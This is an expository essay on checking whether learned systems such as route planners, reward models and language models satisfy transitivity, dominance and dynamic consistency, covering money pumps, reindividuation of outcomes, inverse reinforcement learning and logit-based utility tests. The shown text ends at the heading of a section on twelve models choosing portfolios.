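# Checking transitivity, dominance and dynamic consistency in learned AI systems

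## The three conditions when the utility function is written down

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among its options, where an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of the theory concerns whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, rather than whether they are wise or kind. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks A above B and B above C to also rank A above C. Dominance requires it to take an option that is better in some respect and worse in none. Dynamic consistency requires it to carry out its plans unless it learns something it had not foreseen.

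Philosophers and economists developed these conditions for people, but they also apply to software. If a programmer has written a formula that scores every option, anyone can read the formula to see whether the conditions hold. They are harder to check in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure adjusts using examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes a scoring rule for the network, and it may not have one. This section describes the easier case first, for comparison.

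### Preferences and the conditions on them

A preference relation records which options in a stated set an agent ranks above which others. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ∼ B that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B that it finds A at least as good as B. A ≽ B is enough to define the other two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains: A ≻ B holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and A ∼ B holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

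The relation is complete if, for any A and B in the set, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A diner has complete preferences over a menu if, for any two dishes, she can name the one she would rather have or say that she honestly doesn't mind. (Many philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, deny that rationality requires completeness.)

A preference relation is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. Preferences can violate transitivity even when there is a sensible reason for each one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth, so her preferences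 form a cycle.

For dominance, describe each option as a list of features, arranged so that more is always better: A = (a₁, …, aₙ) and B = (b₁, …, bₙ). If aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one, then A ≻ B. Two websites offer the same hotel room for the same nights, and one charges $10 less; dominance says to book the cheaper. It is silent about a cheaper room with a worse view. (Decision theorists also state versions of the condition for gambles.)

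Dynamic consistency relates an agent's earlier preferences to its later ones. Let h be the first part of a plan, and let p and q be two ways of continuing it. If the agent initially prefers h followed by p to h followed by q, then it should still prefer p to q after h has happened, provided it has learned nothing unforeseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a familiar example of failure, in which someone wants and plans to save for retirement, but each time she could save, she prefers to spend the money on a small indulgence. The usual explanation is discounting, which means giving nearer rewards more weight.

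### Why one number per option rules out cycles

A utility function u assigns each option a number so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). An agent with such a function cannot have the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) greater than itself.

The proof depends on the number being fixed. If A could be worth 5 when the alternative is B and 2 when the alternative is C, the inequalities could no longer be chained together, and the preferences could form a cycle.

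Conversely, any complete and transitive preference relation over finitely many options can be represented by a utility function. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options that A is at least as good as. Having a utility function in this sense therefore means only that the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or cubing all of them would represent the same preferences.

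The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost the agent money. Gustafsson retells a story from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it brings more prestige for only a little less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences and charges her $20 for each swap. She moves from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. She ends up with her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps, which makes her a "money pump".

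Philosophers dispute whether this shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. The story assumes that contracts and money can be combined into one package, and that each further swap is worth some money to the candidate however much she has already paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this way of combining preferences as far from uncontroversial. A candidate who knows the dean's plan can also stop him. She sees that if she takes the second swap, she will take the third as well and end up with the full professorship less $60, which she likes less than the assistant professorship. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with something she prefers to what she started with.

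Gustafsson grants this and redesigns the pump. In his version, the dean asks for a small payment at the start. If the candidate pays, she keeps the full professorship and gets no further offers. If she refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange; if she refuses that, the assistant post; and if she refuses that too, she keeps the full professorship for nothing. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last step she would take the assistant post, since she prefers it to the full professorship. At the step before, she would therefore take the associate post, which she prefers to the assistant post. So she pays at the start, because she prefers the full professorship less a small sum to the associate post. Her foresight leads her to pay for a position she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

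McClennen and Gauthier, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, offer one remaining way to avoid the loss. They hold that a rational agent can settle on a plan and stick to it even against its preference at the time. A candidate like that would resolve to refuse every offer and keep her money. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness is not a rational solution. Nobody has settled the question, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer. If an agent accepts only trades that raise a fixed score, and losing money lowers that score, then no series of trades can bring the agent back to where it began with less money.

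### A route planner

Suppose a programmer writes a route planner that scores every route by the formula

score = −minutes − 2 × dollars

and picks the route with the highest score. A dollar counts for as much as two minutes, which puts an hour of the driver's time at $30. Three routes lead to the airport.

| Route | Minutes | Dollars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Toll road | 30 | 6 | −42 |
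| Back road | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The planner scores the ring road −40, the toll road −42 and the back road −50. It ranks the ring road above the toll road and the toll road above the back road, so it must also rank the ring road above the back road. The same holds for any planner that ranks routes by a single numerical score, whatever the score measures, because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

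Dominance does depend on what is in the formula. The ring road dominates the back road because it costs the same and is ten minutes faster. In general, if one route takes m fewer minutes than another and costs d fewer dollars, its score is higher by m + 2d, which is positive whenever neither m nor d is negative and at least one is positive. Dominance therefore holds as long as minutes and dollars both lower a route's score, whatever their weights. If each dollar subtracted one point instead of two, the toll road would score −36 and rank first, but the ring road would still beat the back road. If dollars raised a route's score instead, the planner would violate dominance by choosing a toll road over an equally fast free road, though its ranking would still be transitive.

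For dynamic consistency, suppose that the ring road and the toll road share their first leg, a free ten-minute drive to a junction. That leg scores −10. From the junction the ring road has 30 minutes to go, for −30, and the toll road has 20 minutes and $6 to go, for −32. At the start the ring road led by two points, and at the junction it still leads by two, because the planner has taken the same −10 off both totals. It can forget the road behind it and its plan will stand. (If a crash closes the ring road in the meantime and the planner switches, it has learned something, and that is no inconsistency.)

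A small change to the formula breaks dynamic consistency. Suppose the planner also subtracts five points for any trip of more than 35 minutes. From home, the ring road now scores −45 and the toll road −42, so the driver sets out for the toll road. At the junction, the planner scores only the rest of the journey. The ring road has 30 minutes to go, so it avoids the penalty and scores −30 against −32 for the toll road. The planner therefore switches to the ring road, although nothing unexpected has happened. To keep to its original plan, it would have to include the ten minutes already driven and score the whole trip, which gives −45 and −42 as before.

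Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out what forgetting requires. They call preferences memoryless if two futures compare in the same way whatever came before them. Given the axioms for choice under risk, they prove that preferences are memoryless exactly when the utility of a journey has the form

u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + m(first step) × u(the rest)

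where m is some positive number. Plain adding is the special case in which m is always 1, and it needs a stronger axiom. So a planner that adds up its legs satisfies more than it strictly has to.

### When the outcome is uncertain

The table treats every journey time as known. When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough, because we must also compare a sure loss of 42 points with a gamble between losing 40 and losing 50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed this in the 1940s with four axioms on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that the preference between A and B stay the same if a coin toss replaces both with the same third option on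 heads and leaves them unchanged on tails.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if it ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The relative sizes of the differences between utilities now matter as well as their order, because only changes of scale and zero point preserve the ranking of lotteries. If the planner ranks lotteries by expected score, the toll road, which scores −42, is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the ring road and a 20 per cent chance of the back road: 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−50) = −42.

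A safety engineer might want to drop the continuity axiom. If no saving of time could justify any added probability of a fatal crash, however small, then no gamble between a faster trip and a fatal crash is exactly as good as a slower, safe trip. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, an agent can still rank lotteries by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. These preferences are still transitive, so transitivity doesn't require a single number per option.

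### A planner trained on drivers' choices

The invented planner has a real counterpart that learned its scores. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares two ways of ranking routes. One is a hand-tuned formula that adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers scores that would explain observed behaviour, in this case about 110 million routes that people had driven with navigation switched on. For car journeys worldwide, the learned planner's top route exactly matched the driver's in 49.6 per cent of test cases, against 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned formula.

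The learned planner still gives every road segment a fixed score and adds the scores up, so the arguments for transitivity and dynamic consistency still apply. But it no longer has a written exchange rate like the 2. Drivers' routes reflect how they weigh time against distance, hills, safety and scenery, but nobody specifies the rates. The planner learns an implicit trade-off, which is a rate of exchange between goods that shows only in a system's choices and isn't stored as a number. The largest version has about 360 million adjustable numbers. Nearly all of them are corrections to individual road segments, and a neural network with some 144,000 weights supplies the rest of the score from features such as travel time, surface and speed limit. To find out how many minutes a paved surface is worth, someone would have to change the surface in the input and see how the score changes. The answer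 could differ between segments, and also between regions, since each region has its own model.

Dominance can no longer be read off the scores either. The researchers constrained the scores never to rise above zero, but a segment with a negative score can still outscore a faster one that is identical in every other respect. Seeing a score also doesn't explain it. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training put a large positive correction on that segment. The correction is a single legible number, but the gate can't be inferred from it. The researchers also note in passing that more than one set of scores can produce the same routes, so even a perfect fit to what drivers do would not identify what they want.

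A language model has no adding-up step either. It is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the text a user enters, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model will recommend the ring road over the toll road, but nothing in its design requires it to give either road a fixed score.

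## Why a trained network cannot be checked the same way

A trained network turns inputs into scores, as the written formula does, but nobody can read the three conditions off it in the same way. Some of the obstacles come from the network and others from the idea of a preference. They can prevent us from proving that a condition holds, showing that it fails, or saying what a result means.

### Exchange rates that hold only locally

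For any score that depends on minutes and dollars, the exchange rate between the two at a given route is the ratio of two partial derivatives, (∂score/∂minutes) / (∂score/∂dollars). A partial derivative is the rate at which the score changes as one input changes and the other stays fixed. For the written planner, the ratio is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 dollars a minute on every route, or $30 an hour.

Now add one unit of a kind common in neural networks, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line:

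score = −minutes − 2 × dollars − 3 × max(0, minutes − 45)

Up to 45 minutes, the ratio is still 0.5. Beyond 45 minutes, each further minute subtracts four points instead of one, so the ratio is 2 and the driver's time is worth $120 an hour. The planner therefore has no single value of time. A full network has layers of such units, whose thresholds depend on many inputs at once, and the rate can change wherever a route crosses a threshold.

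Transport researchers compute these ratios. In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) trained networks on a Singapore survey of how people would choose to travel, and derived values of time from the slopes. They found the results more reliable when averaged over many travellers or training runs than when taken from a single one. This is partly because training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce very different networks that predict about equally well. A check of one network's ratios may therefore not hold for the other.

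A slope can also have the wrong sign. Suppose training had added 3 × max(0, dollars − 10) to the written planner's score. Each dollar above ten would then raise the score by one point, and the planner would choose a $15 toll road over an equally fast one at $12. Training would not have corrected this error if the data contained few tolls above $10 and those were on popular roads.

*Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how often such reversals occur by slightly raising the cost of one way of travelling for each traveller and recording whether the predicted probability of choosing it falls. In a linear model with a negative weight on cost, it always falls. Ordinary networks trained on travel surveys from Chicago and London had no such guarantee. Adding a training penalty for slopes of the wrong sign raised the share of correct responses by around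 6 percentage points, and by about 20 when the sample was small. The gain was around 65 points on test data unlike the training data, where some ordinary networks did badly. But the penalty only discourages wrong slopes and does not rule them out, and the measure covers only the travellers in the data.

Language models are harder still to check because they have no numerical input for minutes. In "the toll road takes 30 minutes and costs $6", changing 30 to 31 replaces one piece of text with another, with no continuous change between them from which to calculate a slope. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and one can differentiate with respect to those numbers, but none of them represents minutes.

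Researchers can work around this by varying the attributes in the prompt and fitting a simple choice model to the answers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does so for choices between two alternatives. In the usual version of such a model, utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, and the willingness to pay for a view is the weight on the view divided by the weight on price. This formula makes the fitted rate constant, even if the language model trades the view against price differently from one prompt to another. A language model has no fixed weights on minutes and dollars, so the proof of dominance that worked for the written planner doesn't apply to it.

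### What counts as the same option

Suppose a language model always picks the route listed first. It picks the ring road when offered "ring road or toll road", and the toll road when offered "toll road or ring road". These choices seem contradictory unless one treats "ring road, listed first" and "ring road, listed second" as different outcomes. If every first-listed option then has a utility of 1 and every second-listed option has a utility of 0, all the model's choices maximise utility.

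The philosopher John Broome noticed that this manoeuvre can explain away too many apparent violations. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a chance to go climbing. His preferences form a cycle, but they aren't obviously foolish. If we split "home" into "home without cowardice" and "home with cowardice", the cycle disappears.

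The trouble is that the same repair is available to anyone. Filipović's Herb wants only a high return on his money, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, depending on how he happens to feel about each pairing. He too can split an option, into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". In general, any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A becomes

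(A when the alternative is B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ (A when the alternative is C)

which is transitive. Splitting A lets its utility change with the alternative, and transitivity then forbids nothing.

A similar construction covers whole courses of action. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, considers an agent's policy, meaning a rule that gives its action after every possible history. Define

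U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so the agent maximises U perfectly. The same is true of a car that drives in circles until it runs out of petrol. Shah was arguing against the claim that theorems about coherent choice show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws on his argument and accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. No record of choices can therefore refute the claim that a system maximises some utility function, unless the tester limits what the function may depend on.

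Once we limit what utility may depend on, the conditions rule out some behavior again. If utility may depend only on which road the driver takes, a model that always picks the first-listed road has no consistent strict preference between roads. Justifying the limit is harder. Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list is not, for somebody who cares only about returns.

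Filipović objects that the test is circular. He imagines a Maurice who would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. We can't decide whether feeling silly makes a new outcome without already knowing whether it is rational for Maurice to let that feeling affect his preferences. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains.

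James Dreier suggested asking the agent instead. Maurice would be asked whether he prefers staying at home, in a case where the only alternative was Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but if he would prefer staying at home, he does care what the alternative was. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with a character called Mauricette, who has the same cycle because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test. Mamou holds that decision theory assumes a description containing everything that matters to the agent and does not provide a way to judge whether that description is right.

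This hardly matters for the order of a list, since few people would defend a preference for whichever road comes first, but other cases are less clear. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. A tester who records only "sure" and "gamble" will find a reversal, which disappears if the tester also records earlier winnings. The tester therefore has to list the outcomes in advance, because a failure is relative to that list of outcomes and falsification is impossible without it.

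### Preference, belief and error

A driver passes the exit for the toll road every morning, though the toll road is ten minutes faster. She may think $6 is too much to pay, she may wrongly believe the toll road is slower, or she may mean to take it and keep missing the exit. A planner trained only on her routes gives the toll road a lower score in all three cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity extends to every reward function. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p converts a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function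 R, some planner p makes (p, R) compatible with π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

They then give three compatible pairs that no one would accept as a description of the driver:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her usual route regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
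- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

The second is Shah's utility function again. More observation would not rule out any of these, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three absurd pairs consist of π and a few extra lines, which puts them among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of the driver will be longer, because it has to include her thrift and her lapses of attention. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the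 planner's response to it takes very little code, so every realistic account has a counterpart of about the same length in which the driver wants the opposite.

The result depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the realistic account is a single character long, so the argument needs a "reasonable" language, and there is no agreed definition of that. Still, it would be odd to rest a claim about what somebody wants on the choice of a programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that these can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree.

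Some ambiguity is easier to reduce. Lazzati and Metelli assume an agent that plans perfectly for a known reward, and try to learn only its attitude to risk. Observing the agent in one environment leaves a set of utility functions that fit its behaviour, and some of them wrongly predict what it would do elsewhere. Observing it in several environments reduces this ambiguity, but more environments may not help if the agent can make mistakes.

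Researchers in this field often assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make their mistakes at random. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If a language model tends to pick the first-listed option, and the tester always lists the cheaper road first, a tester who assumes random error will mistake that tendency for a preference for saving money.

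Preferences are also hard to distinguish from beliefs in language models, because the models are trained to predict text. If a model assigns "toll" a high probability after "most drivers take the", it is making a forecast about drivers. It computes the probability of "toll" after "I would take the" in the same way, but a tester is inclined to read that probability as a preference.

Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, show that the same network outputs can imply different preferences depending on how they are interpreted. They trained a network to translate English into German and scored its output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Taking the most probable token at each step gave a score of 25.6. A wider search, which kept 1,024 candidates and found sentences the network rated as more probable overall, scored only 8.6. The network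 gave an empty translation a probability of about one in ten thousand, while human translations got about one in 10¹⁸ on average. If probability measured preference, the network would prefer no translation at all to a good one. Huang and Yuan instead propose treating the next-token scores as an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the options matters.

So if a tester finds a cycle, it may come from the model's ranking of the outcomes, its beliefs about them, or how it turns the two into an answer. This makes the cycle hard to interpret. The theorem concerns only behaviour, though, and with a network, unlike with a driver, the observer also has the weights. These might show where the cycle comes from if they contained a separate reward function and planner, but nothing in the training requires them to.

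### Too many cases to try

Suppose the tester has settled all of this and listed 510 outcomes. They form 510 × 509 / 2 = 129,795 pairs and 510 × 509 × 508 / 6 = 21,978,620 triples. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 259,590 questions. Asking each question ten times brings the total to nearly 2.6 million, which is expensive but feasible. The triples need no further questions, because a computer can search the recorded answers for cycles.

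A tester with less money could draw triples at random. If 3,000 random triples contain no cycle, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one triple in a thousand is cyclic. Almost 22,000 triples could still be cyclic.

Asking about only a fraction of the pairs would save effort, but it can't establish that the preferences are transitive across all of them. If they are transitive, 510 numbers can represent all 129,795 comparisons, so one could fit the numbers to the answers and predict the rest. Those predictions assume transitivity for the pairs that nobody has asked about.

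Lotteries make the list much longer. Mixing each pair of outcomes in steps of 10 per cent gives 1,168,155 gambles, which form about 680 billion pairs. Text allows even more inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten tokens. The tester also cannot assume that a network will treat an untested input like the similar inputs that were tested. Wang and colleagues point out that a tiny change to an image can make a network misclassify it with very high confidence, and they warn that choice networks can be irregular in the same way.

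None of this applies to the written planner or the one that Google trained, because adding up fixed scores guarantees transitivity for every possible route. For a system without that structure, a single cycle that recurs whenever the tester repeats the questions shows that the preferences over the listed outcomes aren't transitive. But finding triples without a cycle, however many, can't prove that the preferences are transitive beyond the list. A proof would have to start from the weights, and the amount of computation required is a separate problem.

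### Answers that vary with sampling and wording

Even the cycle that comes back is harder to find than it sounds, because of sampling. Before a model draws a token, it computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(logit of A − logit of B)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. If the logit of A is higher by 1, the model answers "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2.

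*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to the random utility model, a standard model in economics. In that model, each option has a fixed utility, a new random amount is added to it at every choice, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. The logits correspond to the fixed utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the random amounts.

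A system of this kind can produce cycles even when its underlying scores are transitive. If options A, B and C have logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 in every comparison, and the system samples at a temperature of 1, then A beats B with probability 0.62, B beats C with probability 0.62, and C beats A with probability 0.27. The chance of getting all three answers is about 0.10, and the opposite cycle is equally likely. A tester who asks each question once will see a cycle about one time in five.

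Noise also gets in the way of interpretation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* cites a result by Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) that, in such models, the frequency of a choice may not identify how averse to risk the agent is. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and its utility for x dollars is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a

where a larger a means more aversion to risk. With a = 0.2, the sure $4 is ahead by 0.59 in expected utility, and at a temperature of 1 the agent takes it 64 per cent of the time. With a = 0.77, the lead is again 0.59 and the agent again takes it 64 per cent of the time. As a grows, all the utilities shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between them. An extremely cautious agent therefore ends up choosing almost by coin toss.

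Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, removes most of the variation between repeats of one prompt, but not the variation between prompts. "The ring road is ten minutes slower" and "the toll road is ten minutes faster" state the same fact, but the network computes new logits for each wording. Researchers have found that the order of the options can also change the answer. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* runs its language model at zero temperature but still uses a random utility model, because it takes the random term to represent unobserved differences between dilemmas rather than between repeats. This is a legitimate use of the random utility model, but the "noise" may then include factors that the language model responds to quite systematically and that the fitted formula omits.

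A cycle among three answers is therefore weak evidence against transitivity if each question was asked only once. To learn more, the tester has to ask each question many times, with the options in both orders and in several wordings, and restate transitivity as a claim about how often the network chooses one option over another.

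## Turning a network's outputs into testable preferences

To test a network's preferences, a tester first has to decide which of its outputs count as choices. Some networks give each option a score, and others compare two options directly. A language model produces text, from which the tester has to extract an answer. The decision matters because some kinds of output cannot produce cyclic preferences, whatever the network has learned.

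### A score for each option

Game-playing programs often contain a value network, which estimates how well a player will do from a given position. Developers of language models use reward models, which read a prompt and a response and output a number for how good the response is. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual way to build one. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the scores r until

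P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

comes close to what people chose. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it has the same form as the rule that turns two logits into probabilities at a temperature of 1.

For a fixed prompt, a reward model is transitive for the same reason as the route planner, because it ranks responses by a single number. Testing it for cycles would only confirm this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that comparisons among n options involve n(n−1)/2 separate probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 numbers with which to reproduce them. If the people who made the comparisons had cyclic preferences, no set of scores could reproduce those preferences, and the reward model would show a ranking that those people do not have.

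A reward model's scores can still change with the prompt. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as the answer. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer, and changed with the framing of the question. *RMGAP* (2026) measures consistency across paraphrases of a request. One leading reward model scored 58 per cent, while two language models that ranked four candidate answers at once scored 16 and 10 per cent. Reward models may therefore be more consistent than language models used this way, but they are still far from reliable when a request is reworded.

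### A comparison of two options

Other networks take two responses together as input and output the probability that one is better. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls this pairwise scoring. No response has a score of its own, so the comparisons can form a cycle. They can also depend on the order in which the two responses are presented.

One design removes the effect of order but leaves room for cycles. In the General Preference Model, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain it, the network turns each response into a list of numbers v and scores a pair by

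s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

where the matrix W guarantees that s(A, B) = −s(B, A). Swapping the responses flips the sign and does nothing else. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then behave like rock, paper and scissors: each beats the next by a score of 0.87, or about 70 per cent of the time.

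Huang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any such scoring function splits into a part that comes from individual scores and a part that is purely cyclic. Their model with both parts did better on a standard benchmark than models with only one, but in one reported case by just 1.23 per cent, so allowing for cycles seems to have helped only a little there. Pairwise networks are useful to a tester because their design does not rule out cycles, so a cycle in a network's outputs is evidence about what it has learned.

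### From logits to utilities

A language model's logits are hard to use as scores when the model can answer in any words. When Christian and colleagues looked at language models' probabilities instead of reward models' scores, common words such as "The" and "A" ranked near the top. A forced choice avoids this by labeling the options and asking the model to answer with only a label.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster work out when the logits of the labels can count as utilities. They first prove that sampling a token is equivalent to choosing under the random utility model.

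Let u_i be the logit of token i and τ the temperature. Suppose the system picks the token with the highest total u_i + τε_i, where each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε < x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Token i beats token j if ε_j < ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. For a given ε_i, the chance that token i beats all the others is the product of the separate chances. Averaging over every possible ε_i, with the substitution t = e^(−ε_i), leaves

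P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j e^((u_j − u_i)/τ)

and 1/K is the same as e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ). This last expression is the softmax, the rule by which language models turn logits into probabilities.

The formula depends on the shape of the noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gaussian noise would give a different formula, due to Thurstone. Economists who study people have to assume a shape, but a language model's sampling rule determines it.

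The proof applies to any network that ends in a softmax, including one that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. It does not show that a language model has preferences. For that, Buchanan and Foster need an assumption:

u_i(x) = κV_i(x) + ζ(x)

Here x is the prompt and V_i is the utility of the option that label i stands for. The scale κ is positive and the same for every prompt. The term ζ may change from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for every label, so subtracting one logit from another removes it. If an option keeps the same V in every prompt, the gap between two logits measures how strongly the model prefers one option to the other. Huang and Yuan used only the order of the logits.

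A single prompt cannot show whether V is stable, because rankings within one menu are transitive by construction. If a prompt lists three roads and their labels get logits of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3, those numbers put the roads in order, as any three different numbers would. Adding noise does not change this. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that, in random utility models generally, each draw of the noise produces another set of numbers, which again puts the options in order.

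Separate prompts are different, because the network calculates new logits each time.

| Prompt offers | Logits |
|---|---|
| Ring road or toll road | Ring 1.2, toll 0.7 |
| Toll road or back road | Toll 0.9, back 0.3 |
| Back road or ring road | Back 0.8, ring 0.4 |

The language model ranks the two roads in each prompt without contradiction, but its three rankings together form a cycle. Testing whether a model is transitive therefore requires comparing its rankings across prompts.

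Even if the rankings are transitive, the gaps may not fit a utility function. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that one score per option can exactly reproduce a set of log odds (logit gaps, at a temperature of 1) if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle. Suppose the ring road leads the toll road by 0.5, the toll road leads the back road by 0.5, and the ring road leads the back road by only 0.2. The ranking is transitive, but the sum around the cycle is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so no fixed scores could produce these gaps. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test would not detect this because it checks only which option leads.

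### Removing the effect of position

Language models often have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label in the list. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster ask each question twice, with the options swapped, and calculate

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror)

where Δu is the logit of A minus the logit of B in the original order and Δu_mirror is the same difference after the swap. For example:

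- Ring road is A and toll road is B: Δu = 1.5
- Toll road is A and ring road is B: Δu_mirror = 0.5

The model favours A both times. Half the difference, (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, is its preference for the ring road. Half the sum, (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, is the bonus either road gets for being A. Since A always comes first, the method cannot separate a bias towards the first option from a bias towards the letter A, but taking half the difference removes both. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

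The correction assumes that the bonus is the same in both orders. If it were 1.3 with the ring road first and 0.7 with the toll road first, the true preference for the ring road would be only 0.2, but the logits would be the same, so the error could not be detected from two measurements. The bonus also depends on which portfolios are on offer. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), it averaged 0.3 on one set of menus and about −1.0 on menus drawn at random. This variation does not invalidate the correction, which works on one menu at a time, but it gives some reason to doubt that the bonus is the same in both orders.

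### Twelve models choosing portfolios

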